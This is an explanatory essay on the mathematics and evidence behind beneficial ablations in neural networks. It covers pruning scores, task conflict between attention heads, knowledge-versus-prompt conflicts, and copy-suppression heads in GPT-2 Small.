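A neuron or an attention head computes some numbers h from the residual stream, multiplies them by its output weights W, and adds the result, Wh, back to the stream. Multiplying this output by a gate s gives sWh, so s = 1 is the intact network and s = 0 is zero ablation. Let L(s) be the average training loss as a function of s, with all weights held fixed.

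Multiplying the output by s has the same effect as multiplying every weight in W by s. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss at full strength is

L′(1) = Σ Wᵢ × ∂L/∂Wᵢ

which is the inner product of the output weights and their gradient. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, used this identity to choose which neurons to prune from image-recognition networks. At a stationary point every ∂L/∂Wᵢ is zero, so L′(1) is zero too, and turning the gate down very slightly makes practically no difference to the training loss.

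Most large training runs also use weight decay. In its simplest form this adds a penalty of (k/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and k sets the strength. At a stationary point of the combined objective, the loss and the penalty pull each weight equally hard in opposite directions, so ∂L/∂Wᵢ = −kWᵢ. Substituting this into the slope gives

L′(1) = −k‖W‖²

The slope is negative, so a slight weakening of the part raises the training loss. For example, if k is 0.0001 and ‖W‖² is 100, turning the gate down from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.0001 nats. Weight decay steadily shrinks any weight unless the loss gradient counteracts it, so a weight that remains at the end of training must be helping to reduce the loss, at least slightly. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient by a positive factor before it applies the decay,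 which changes the size of the slope but not its sign.

### Removing a neuron from the last layer

The slope at s = 1 describes small changes, and removal goes all the way to s = 0. For neurons in the last layer the slope is nevertheless enough, provided that the final rescaling step divides the stream by a constant. Between such a neuron and the logits there is then only a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so each logit is a straight-line function of s. (Heads in the last layer don't qualify, because that layer's neurons read their output.) If z_j is the logit of token j and y is the token that actually came next, the loss is

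loss = −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_j)

This function, called cross-entropy, is convex in the logits: halfway between two sets of logits, the loss is never higher than the average of the losses at the two ends. It stays convex when the logits move along a straight line, and an average of convex functions is convex, so L(s) is convex as well. A convex curve never drops below any of its tangents. Following the tangent at s = 1 back to s = 0 gives

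L(0) ≥ L(1) − L′(1)

Without weight decay, L′(1) is zero at a stationary point, so removing the neuron cannot lower the training loss. With weight decay, removing it raises the loss by at least k‖W‖². The same holds for removing any group of last-layer neurons, because the logits change linearly with all their gates together. The earlier example of two heads that each add 1 when the ideal total is 1 could not occur among these neurons at a stationary point, because weakening both slightly would already lower the loss.

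In a real transformer, removing a neuron changes the divisor, so the result is approximate. Freezing the divisor during the ablation doesn't make the result exact, because the divisor could change while training adjusted the weights.

### A hump between full strength and removal

Heads, and neurons in earlier layers, affect the logits through later layers whose response to s is not a straight line. The loss along the gate can then curve either way. Take this made-up curve:

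L(s) = 3s⁴ − 7s³ + 4.5s²

| s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(s) | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.527 | 0.497 | 0.438 | 0.184 | 0 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the gate's strength s is 3s(4s − 3)(s − 1). The loss has a local minimum at full strength (s = 1), a slightly higher local maximum at s = 0.75 and a much lower minimum at s = 0. Removing the part lowers the loss by 0.5, but gradient descent with small steps cannot find this improvement from s = 1. If a disturbance lowers the gate to 0.9, the slope is −0.16, so the next steps raise it again. The part has to lose about 39% of its strength before the loss falls below its starting value.

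A network could behave like this if its later layers had learned to use a component's signal at full strength, processed it incorrectly at three-quarter strength, and used a better source of the same information when the signal was absent. Training adjusts all the weights together, so there might be a path that avoids the rise in loss at partial strength by changing other weights too. But at a true local minimum, no such path begins by lowering the loss.

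The curve proves only that a hump is possible. To look for one in a trained network, a researcher could set the gate to a series of values between 1 and 0 and plot the training loss at each. The slope at s = 1 can't replace this plot, because a gradient describes the loss only very near the current weights, even when averaged over many inputs. Li and Janson give this as a reason for preferring ablation to gradients.

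A stationary point can also be a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. If the gate is one of those directions, lowering s even slightly below 1 reduces the loss.

### Scores that predict the effect of removal

Researchers pruning networks encountered the vanishing slope decades ago, because they wanted a quick estimate of each part's importance. Mozer and Smolensky introduced the gate for this purpose in *Skeletonization* in the late 1980s. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Computing that directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from the slope at s = 1.

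The estimate of a unit's importance gets worse as training succeeds. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, a small network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four of its inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounted for 15 of the 16 cases, and the other learned the single exception. The rule unit should have scored higher, but with the squared error used in training it scored 0.029 and the exception unit scored 0.033. The network always learned the exception last, and by then the errors on the other 15 cases were close to zero, so those cases added almost nothing to the slope of the error. Mozer and Smolensky switched to the absolute error for scoring, because its slope doesn't shrink as the output approaches the target, and the scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

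Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), took the zero slope as their starting point. If training has converged, the first-order effect of deleting a weight is nil, and the leading term is the second-order one. They scored each weight by

saliency = h × u² / 2

where u is the weight's value and h is the second derivative of the training error with respect to it, a measure of how sharply the error curves. They deleted the weights with the lowest scores from a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in training error well for about the first 800 deletions. After that the prediction and the result diverged, partly because the method ignores interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), dropped that simplification.

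At a minimum of the loss, h cannot be negative, so this score can never identify a harmful weight. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, points out that the score also assumes the curvature stays constant as the weight goes to zero. This assumption fails badly in the hump example. If we treat the gate as the weight, u = 1 and the second derivative is 3, so the score predicts that removal will raise the loss by 1.5, but removal actually lowers it by 0.5.

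Michel and colleagues returned to using the slope to rank attention heads, but took its absolute value on each text before averaging. They found this crucial because strongly positive slopes on some texts otherwise cancel strongly negative slopes on others. At a stationary point without weight decay, the slopes cancel completely over the training data. If a head's slope is +0.3 on half of the texts and −0.3 on the other half, the ordinary average is 0, the same as for a head that does nothing, while the average of the absolute values is 0.3.

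The absolute value keeps the size of a head's influence and discards its direction. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the slopes on individual examples follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. So a high score means that the head's effect varies a lot from text to text. It doesn't indicate whether the network would be better off without the head.

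The same 2016 study compared the two kinds of ranking using exact measurements instead of estimates. The researchers further trained an image network to recognise 200 bird species, then measured how the loss changed when they removed each of its 4,224 feature maps (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image). Removing some maps lowered the loss, but pruning those maps first gave lower accuracy than starting with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. Each large change, even a beneficial one, disturbs the rest of the network, and the disturbances add up. This may also be why Michel and colleagues' translation model did worse when they started by pruning the heads whose individual removal had raised its score.

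### Whether training reaches a stationary point

Large training runs generally don't end at a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found that the gradient stays away from zero even after the training loss has levelled off. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proved that many networks have no useful stationary point to reach. A rescaling step cancels any uniform stretching of the weights that feed it, so the stretching doesn't change the loss, and the inner product of those weights and their loss gradient is always zero. With weight decay of strength k, that inner product would have to equal −k‖W‖² at a stationary point, which is possible only if the weights are all zero.

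In a typical transformer, doubling every contribution to the residual stream, including the initial token vectors, doubles the stream, and the rescaling at the entrance to each layer undoes the change. The gate slopes of these contributions therefore add up to zero throughout training. If slightly weakening some contributions would raise the training loss, slightly weakening others must lower it.

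What the weights can reach is a balance in size. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, tracks the squared length of a layer's weights from one step to the next. Each step uses a small batch of text, so its gradient is noisy, and random steps tend to lengthen the weights while weight decay shortens them. Setting the average change in Defazio's equation to zero, and dropping the very small terms, gives the average slope for a component's output weights under plain gradient descent:

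L′(1) ≈ (η/2) × G − k‖W‖²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and G is the average squared length of the noisy gradient. The second term is the earlier weight-decay result. The first term is positive, so enough noise can make the slope positive, and weakening the part slightly would then lower the training loss. Training schedules usually reduce η to nearly zero by the end, which shrinks the noise term, but G can rise at the same time. In a language model with 120 million weights, Defazio saw the length of the gradient more than double late in training.

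Different weights in one network can also reach this balance at different times, or not at all. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a language model's training, the weights that determine where heads attend stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens. The weights that determine what information heads pass on kept growing, but more and more slowly.

### Possible explanations for a beneficial ablation

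If removing a part improves a score, the derivation leaves five possible explanations, and more than one may apply:

1. The score uses different data or a different measure from the training objective. At a stationary point without weight decay, a head's slopes on the various kinds of training text average to zero, so if weakening it slightly helps with arithmetic, it must hurt somewhere else. The two conflicting tasks in the small attention model of Nguyen and colleagues are an example. New examples of the same task also count as different data. As for the measure, Le Cun and colleagues cut a whole layer out of an earlier digit-reading network. Its squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on the test data, yet it classified more of the test digits correctly.

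2. The harmful connection is not a free parameter. The derivation assumes that gradient descent can adjust the part's weights independently, but a connection between two features may depend on weights that many other features share, in which case training cannot remove it alone.

3. There is a hump in the loss between full strength and removal. The part must then lie before the last layer, or act through the final rescaling.

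4. Training has not reached a stationary point. The bird-recognition network is a likely case. Its test accuracy was 72.2% when the researchers measured the effect of removing each feature map, and further training without any pruning raised it to 75%.

5. The gain is an artefact of the measurement. The value that replaces the part's output may itself help, or the best of many removals may have won by luck. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads cut verbatim recall of training text by 44% to 94% in three models, and in several cases also improved their language modelling. But the researchers measured that improvement on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so some of it may be due to selection.

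## Parts that help one task and hurt another

A model that learns several tasks uses the same weights for all of them, and the weights with the lowest combined loss may not be the best for any single task. An attention head can therefore help one task and harm another. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that this might explain the benchmark gains they had measured, and their proof for a very small attention model shows how gradient descent can produce such a head.

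### Two tasks that share an input

Each task makes up half of the training data. U, V and W are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers.

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

U appears in both inputs, but only task B's answer depends on it.

The model is a single attention layer with three heads. Its prediction simplifies to a weighted sum of the three input numbers,

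prediction = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where each coefficient w is the sum of the three heads' contributions to it. The best coefficient on U is 0 for task A and a for task B. Because U, V and W are independent signs, the average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

The training loss is a quarter of their sum. The tasks don't conflict over w₁ or w₂, so training can set those to exactly b and c. That leaves w₀² + (w₀ − a)², which is lowest at w₀ = a/2.

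When a = 2, the trained coefficient on U is 1, both tasks have an error of 1, and the joint loss is 0.5, the lowest this model can reach. If one head supplies the whole coefficient on U and nothing else, deleting it changes the coefficient to 0. Task A's error then falls to 0, even though training had reached the optimum, while task B's error rises to 4 and the joint loss doubles to 1.0.

A gate on this head shows what happens between full strength and removal, and beyond full strength:

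| Gate | Coefficient on U | Error on A | Error on B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

At full strength, the slope of the error with respect to the gate is +2 for task A and −2 for task B. The slopes sum to zero, as they must at a stationary point without weight decay. Doubling the head's output would help task B exactly as much as deleting the head helps task A. An experimenter who only deletes heads would find the improvement on task A but miss the one on task B.

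### How one head comes to hold the conflicting feature

The joint loss determines only the sum of the heads' contributions, and many different splits give the same sum. If each head supplied a third of every coefficient, with a = 2 and b = 3, deleting one head would leave w₀ = 2/3 and w₁ = 2. Task A's error would rise from 1 to about 1.44, because the deletion would reduce the useful information about V along with the unwanted contribution from U. Whether a deletion helps therefore depends on the split that training produces.

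In this model a head's contribution to one coefficient is

o × v × tanh(q × k)

where q and k determine where the head attends, and v and o determine what it passes on. Every head has its own four weights for every feature. When the weights are small, tanh(q × k) is almost equal to q × k, so the contribution is close to the product of all four. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the product of the other three, multiplied by the error that remains in the coefficient. Larger weights therefore grow much faster than smaller ones.

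Here is a simplified case with made-up numbers. One head's four weights all start at 0.02 and another's all start at 0.01. While the remaining error is roughly constant, a weight u grows at the rate u³, which gives

1/u(t)² = 1/u(0)² − 2t

with t as training time in suitable units. The larger weights shoot upwards as t approaches 1,250. By then the smaller weights have reached only 0.0115. The head with the larger weights brings the coefficient to its target, the error vanishes, and so does the gradient that would have made the other head grow. The other head is left contributing about 0.00000002.

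In the theorem, the weights start at small, distinct random values. If a head's four weights multiply to a negative number, the smallest weight first changes sign, and then all four grow. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the starting weights are small enough, each feature almost certainly ends up concentrated in one head. Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the other features.

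V and W each have a 2/3 chance of being carried by a different head from the one that carries U, so the chance that U has a head to itself is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

This is a lower bound on how often a deletion helps. If one head carries both U and W, deleting it still removes all of task A's error, since task A never uses W, but does more damage to task B. By the same formulas, task A gets the full benefit whenever different heads carry U and V, which happens two times in three.

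Whether each task is confined to its own heads also depends on how many heads the model has. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses attention trained on several regression tasks. Each task gets its own pair of heads when there are two heads per task. With fewer, some heads work on more than one task. In a model with three heads and two tasks, all three heads contributed to both. Deleting a head from a model with too few heads therefore also removes useful information.

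### What the theory assumes

The proof assumes that the features are already given as separate directions, and it restricts the weights so that features cannot mix. It also assumes small random starting weights and a gradient computed over the whole noise-free distribution at every step. Because training uses the whole distribution rather than a limited sample, overfitting cannot explain the benefit of deletion.

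The conflict exists only because the coefficient on U has to be the same in both tasks. Yet the input reveals the task, since its third number is 0 in task A and ±1 in task B. A model that could multiply inputs together could predict

bx₁ + ax₀x₂² + cx₂

which is exactly right on both tasks, because x₂² is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. The neurons of an ordinary transformer can approximate such products, and a prompt usually makes clear whether it asks for a sum or a translation. A language model should therefore face this kind of conflict only where it fails to tell two situations apart, or lacks the capacity to treat them differently.

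Nguyen and colleagues caution that their theorem shows one possible mechanism and doesn't identify the cause of the gains in the three language models they tested. Because they scored only the targeted tasks, nobody knows whether SmolLM3's 13-point gain in arithmetic came with the losses on other tasks that the theory predicts.

Finding that performance drops on another task would support the theory only weakly, because removing almost any active head makes something worse. Turning the heads' gates down gradually would be a better test. If training had converged on a compromise, arithmetic should start to improve as soon as the gates fell below 1, while the loss on other training text got worse at a matching rate. If arithmetic improved only after the gates had fallen far, a hump in the loss would be the more likely explanation.

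### Heads that interfere between languages

Evidence of conflict in trained models predates the theory. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang looked for conflict between languages in XLM-R Base, a model pretrained on many languages. They trained the model further, on English examples alone, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then, for each of 15 languages, they used 512 examples to estimate each attention head's Shapley value, which is its average effect on accuracy when it joins a random group of other heads.

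Averaging a head's effect over many groups of heads can hide the harm it does in the full model. In the earlier example, two heads each add 1 when the ideal total is 1. The first to join improves the result by 1 and the second makes it worse by 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0, even though removing either from the full model would help. Held and Yang partly avoided this problem by ignoring groups with fewer than half of the heads, so their values reflect a mostly intact network. They removed a head only if the upper end of the estimated range for its Shapley value was below zero, and three separate runs selected the same heads.

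The fifth head in layer 6 looked like a clear case of conflict, with a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, it connected the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live".

If removing this head helps other languages at Swahili's expense, Swahili scores should fall. Held and Yang removed the four heads that had negative values for English, including this one, and measured accuracy in every language. Fourteen languages gained between 0.8 and 2.8 points. Swahili fell from 63.4% to 63.3%, or about five answers in 5,000, which is too small a drop to distinguish from zero. They didn't measure the effect on the model's original training task, where performance could have fallen more.

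English itself improved from 84.1% to 85.1%, which conflict between languages does not easily explain. Pretraining on other languages might have left heads that hurt English, but the later training used only English and could have weakened them. Overfitting or unfinished training could explain why those heads still hurt English.

The largest gain in part-of-speech tagging was in Chinese, where removing 18 selected attention heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Random removals generally didn't help, but in Chinese, removing 18 heads at random raised accuracy to 55.3% on average, so about five of the 12 points did not depend on which heads were removed.

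### Stored knowledge against the prompt

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from what the prompt says. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where the two conflict. For example, the researchers told a model that the capital of France is Rome and then asked it for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capitals the model already knew, so its answer showed whether it had used its stored knowledge ("Paris") or followed the prompt ("Rome").

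To score each attention head, the researchers replaced its output with the output it gives when a placeholder hides the relevant word, and kept every other head's output fixed. They measured how much this changed the relative probability of the two answers, then zeroed the heads that most favoured the unwanted source, usually about 5% of the total.

Averaged over eight models, removing attention heads that favoured the prompt raised the share of answers based on stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that favoured stored knowledge raised the share of answers based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Whether a head helps or hurts therefore depends on which source is right.

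Part of that trade-off is arithmetic, since a rise in one share leaves less room for the other. Answers that matched neither source are better evidence of damage. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using questions about capitals and then tried the same removals on other questions. When they asked OPT-1.3B which continent a country is in, removing the heads that favoured stored knowledge cut the share of answers based on it from 19.2% to 1.6%. The share based on the prompt also fell, from 80.8% to 44.1%, so more than half of the answers now matched neither source. The model therefore also needed at least some of those heads to follow the prompt.

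The removals also helped on a more practical task, answering questions using retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues gave three models 1,000 questions, each with five passages. Removing 3% of the heads raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B. Task conflict implies that the removals would hurt when the passages are misleading, but the test didn't check this because every question came with at least one relevant passage. The researchers acknowledged that they had not explored how the removals affected the models' original capabilities.

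In a follow-up, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) measured both the benefit and the harm of removing components on the same facts. They asked Gemma 2B for capitals with no misleading text, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They zeroed the attention heads, the neurons or both in one layer at a time, and recorded the probability of the true capital.

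Nearly every removal made the true capital less probable when there was no misleading text, but more probable after the false paragraph. After the single false sentence, the results were mixed. Removing a layer's attention heads helped in all three situations for six of the 26 layers, and removing a layer's neurons did so for one layer. Removing a whole layer never helped in all three.

These results clearly show the harm expected from task conflict, but they don't trace the conflict to a few heads. Almost every part of the model pushed towards the false answer after the misleading paragraph and towards the true one without it. Some heads even pushed towards one answer after the false sentence and the other after the false paragraph, as the next section discusses. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that altering a single head may not steer a model reliably.

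Removing more of the helpful candidates together did not always help more, either. After the false paragraph, the intact model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the best candidate head raised it to 0.12, removing the best three raised it to 0.24, and removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues think this is because a head's effect depends on its input, which earlier removals change.

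The JuICE paper's theoretical analysis reaches a different result from the 2026 theorem. In its simplified setting, training on separate recall and copying tasks encourages single heads to do both jobs, so deleting such a head would remove both functions. The paper's proposed method, JuICE, adjusts heads rather than deleting them. It runs the model once to record the outputs of selected heads, then runs it again and adds positively or negatively scaled copies of those outputs. It selects only heads for which this adjustment helped, or at least did no harm, in every situation tried.

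### Heads that copy false examples

Prompts often include a few solved examples to show a model what to do. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied what happens when those examples are wrong. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, was given up to 40 labelled examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets. The labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, such as swapping "positive" and "negative" for every film review. With 40 examples, accuracy averaged 65.5% after correct labels and 37.4% after wrong ones.

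Halawi and colleagues suspected that models copy false labels using heads that work like induction heads but match categories instead of identical tokens. When the new item is a vegetable, such a head attends to the labels of earlier vegetables and makes those labels more likely. Using a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, they scored every head by how much more it attended to the labels of items in the same category than to other labels. The five highest-scoring heads raised the logit of the false label by an average of 6.5 more than that of the true one. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was close to zero.

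Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. The selection looks sound because the researchers chose the heads using the toy dataset and measured the benefit on other datasets.

A gap can also narrow because accuracy with correct examples falls, so judging the benefit requires measuring that drop. Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy with correct examples fell by 1.3 points on average, which is small compared with an initial gap of 28 points. The change varied widely across the 14 datasets, from a gain of 5.9 points on the film-review dataset SST-2 to a loss of 9.2 points on another.

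The small average drop in accuracy is weak evidence against task conflict, because these tests were unlikely to show a large one. GPT-J could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones to some extent, so it could often classify them without copying labels from the examples. The drop should be largest on tasks whose rule the model can learn only from the examples. Halawi and his co-authors also found that skipping the late layers often improved accuracy even when the examples were correct, and suggested that the pretraining objective may not match this kind of classification well.

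Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma 2 9B sums with answers that were all too high by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum. After 16 such examples, the model continued the pattern 86% of the time. The researchers traced this behaviour to six attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with the ones they produce after ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed very little.

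The prompts were identical before and after the ablation, so whether it helped depends on which answer counts as correct. The answers after ablation are all right if the examples are mistakes, and all wrong if the examples define the task. The 100% may overstate what removal alone would do, because the replacement outputs came from prompts that demonstrated ordinary addition. Those outputs could have added evidence for the ordinary answer as well as removing evidence for the other one.

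The same trade-off appeared when Ye and colleagues used these six heads in four more pairs of tasks: adding two to each sum, shifting the letter of a multiple-choice answer, shifting letters of the alphabet in a simple cipher, and adding in base 8. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so some sums look the same as in ordinary arithmetic and others need an adjustment. The six heads help the model make that adjustment, but the model often makes it in the wrong place or not at all. The table shows how many of 100 sums of each kind the model got right.

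| Adjustment needed | Example in base 8 | Intact model | Six heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50 | 16 | 0 |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 14 | 0 |

Replacing the heads' outputs would raise accuracy by seven points on a test containing only sums that need no adjustment, so it would count as a beneficial ablation there. On an equal mixture of all three kinds of sum, it would lower accuracy from 41% to 33%.

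## Attention heads that push down the correct answer

Some attention heads lower the logit of the right answer even on a task that the model performs almost perfectly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found two such heads while working out how GPT-2 Small performs the Mary-and-John task (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Each sentence mentions John twice and Mary once, and the model should predict that John gave the drink to Mary.

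GPT-2 Small's score was its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Under softmax, a difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

To find the heads behind this, Wang and his co-authors replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, keeping the outputs of all the other heads fixed. The replacement sharply reduced the logit difference for three heads, the name movers, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. Replacing the contribution of either of two other heads sharply increased the difference. The researchers named these two heads negative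 name movers. They are head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), counting from zero.

In a second test, the researchers used the weights of these heads to calculate which tokens a head would promote if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the calculation with the sign of the weights reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head. So a negative name mover attends to a name and lowers that name's logit, which is almost exactly the opposite of what a name mover does.

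Removing the direct contribution of either negative head improves the model's performance as measured by logit difference. Accuracy has almost no room to improve, since the model already ranks the right name higher nearly every time. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, because confident mistakes incur a very high loss.

A few months earlier, Olsson and colleagues had noticed similar behavior in a few heads of their larger models, those with more than 16 layers. Like induction heads, these heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they lowered the attended token's logit. The researchers listed these "anti-copying" heads among their unexplained observations.

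### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed one explanation for both kinds of head. It studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, instead of on sentences written for one task.

Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war". The process has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, in this case "love".
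2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. L10H7 lowers the token's logit, which makes the alternatives, including "war", more probable.

Copy suppression also happens in ordinary web text. In an article about the passwords of Adobe users, the earlier layers predicted a second "Adobe" where the text had "passwords", and the head lowered that prediction. In a sample from the 5% of predictions that removing the head worsened most, about 80% met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

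The weights provide evidence for the second and third steps that doesn't depend on the choice of text. For every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how the head would change all the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

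To test the attention step, the researchers gave the head the vector that represents a prediction of one token and calculated which token in the vocabulary it would attend to most. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token. The head seems to respond to predictions, because the match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the representation of a token that the model has read. They ran this check because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to compute logits, so a head that simply attends to copies of the token it has just read could also have produced the match.

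They then asked how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D(all but copy suppression removed) / D(everything removed)

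D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result was 76.9%.

The same procedure also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads, though L10H7 had the highest score. KL divergence doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. With loss as the measure instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the size of its effects on individual tokens. Copy suppression is well supported as the head's main function on this text, but much of the head's effect on individual predictions remains unexplained.

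### Harmful on the name task, useful on general text

GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText is about 3.03 nats. According to a graph in the paper, mean-ablating L10H7's direct contribution to the logits raises the loss by 0.0102 nats, and ablating only its influence through later components raises it by 0.0016. The larger increase means the model typically gives the actual next token about 1% less probability. So L10H7 improves predictions on text close to the model's training distribution, even though it lowers the correct answer's logit on the name sentences.

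A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose earlier heads predict a repeated word, giving it a logit 4 higher than that of its only rival, and the word recurs 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 80%, which requires a logit difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A negative head can reduce the difference from 4 to 1.39.

| | Logit difference | Loss when the word recurs | Loss when it doesn't | Average loss |
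|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the negative head | 4.00 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.818 |
| With the negative head | 1.39 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |

The name sentences are like a test that includes only cases where the word recurs. Deleting the negative head would cut the loss on such a test from 0.223 to 0.018, but raise the loss on the full mixture from 0.500 to 0.818. Accuracy on the mixture would be 80% with or without the head, because the repeated word remains the top prediction. Similarly, McDougall and colleagues observed that the negative heads never suppressed the right name in the name sentences enough to change the model's first choice.

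This is a form of the conflict described in the previous section, where two tasks needed different coefficients on the same input. Here, the conflict is between cases where copying is right and cases where it is wrong. The model can't fully distinguish them in advance, so even a perfectly trained model would need to compromise between them.

On real text, L10H7 harms predictions on almost as many tokens as it helps. Half of its total reduction in loss comes from the 5% of predictions it affects most. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, are harmful on most tokens but helpful on average. A test that happened to draw mainly on the harmed tokens would therefore make a useful head look like a defect.

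### Calibration and why such heads form

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, tokens to which it gives a 70% probability should be correct about 70% of the time. McDougall et al. scored GPT-2 Small's overconfidence on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is a model that is always certain, and measured how removing each head's direct contribution changed the score. Most heads increase overconfidence, but L10H7 reduces it, and its effect stands out from all the others.

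The effect is large enough to switch the model between overconfidence and underconfidence. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident, and the paper's graph and definition support this. The paper's text has the direction backwards when it describes the model as becoming underconfident once the head's effect is removed.

Better calibration may be the reason why such heads form, or only a side effect. The researchers offer three theories and call them speculative.

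The first theory is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence. Once a model gives a token a probability near 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right but continues to increase the loss if it is wrong. The calibration result fits this theory, but it also fits the other two.

The second theory is that negative heads form to correct crude copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text that has already used them, so early heads may learn to predict repetition almost indiscriminately. Later heads could then learn to suppress the bad predictions, such as completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". If so, negative heads should appear in training at around the same time as copying heads, which a later section discusses.

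The third theory is that negative heads counteract GPT-2's tendency to repeat the token it has just read. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, and the current token's vector stays in the residual stream, where it raises that token's own logit. Negative heads also exist in models with separate input and output matrices, so this can't be the whole explanation. It might explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 Small and similar models, all of which use one matrix for both.

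None of the three theories explains why training doesn't just weaken the copying heads. One possible reason is that several heads can copy the same token independently, so each might contribute a sensible amount while their total is too high. A later head that responds to the total can correct the excess without weakening a copying head that is active alone. The researchers also point out that a head's main function after training may differ from the reason it formed.

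The same paper also describes an ablation that improves predictions on text close to the whole training distribution. The researchers let the first layer read the token vectors as usual, then subtracted those vectors from the residual stream before the later layers. The loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044 over about three million predictions on OpenWebText. They credit the discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

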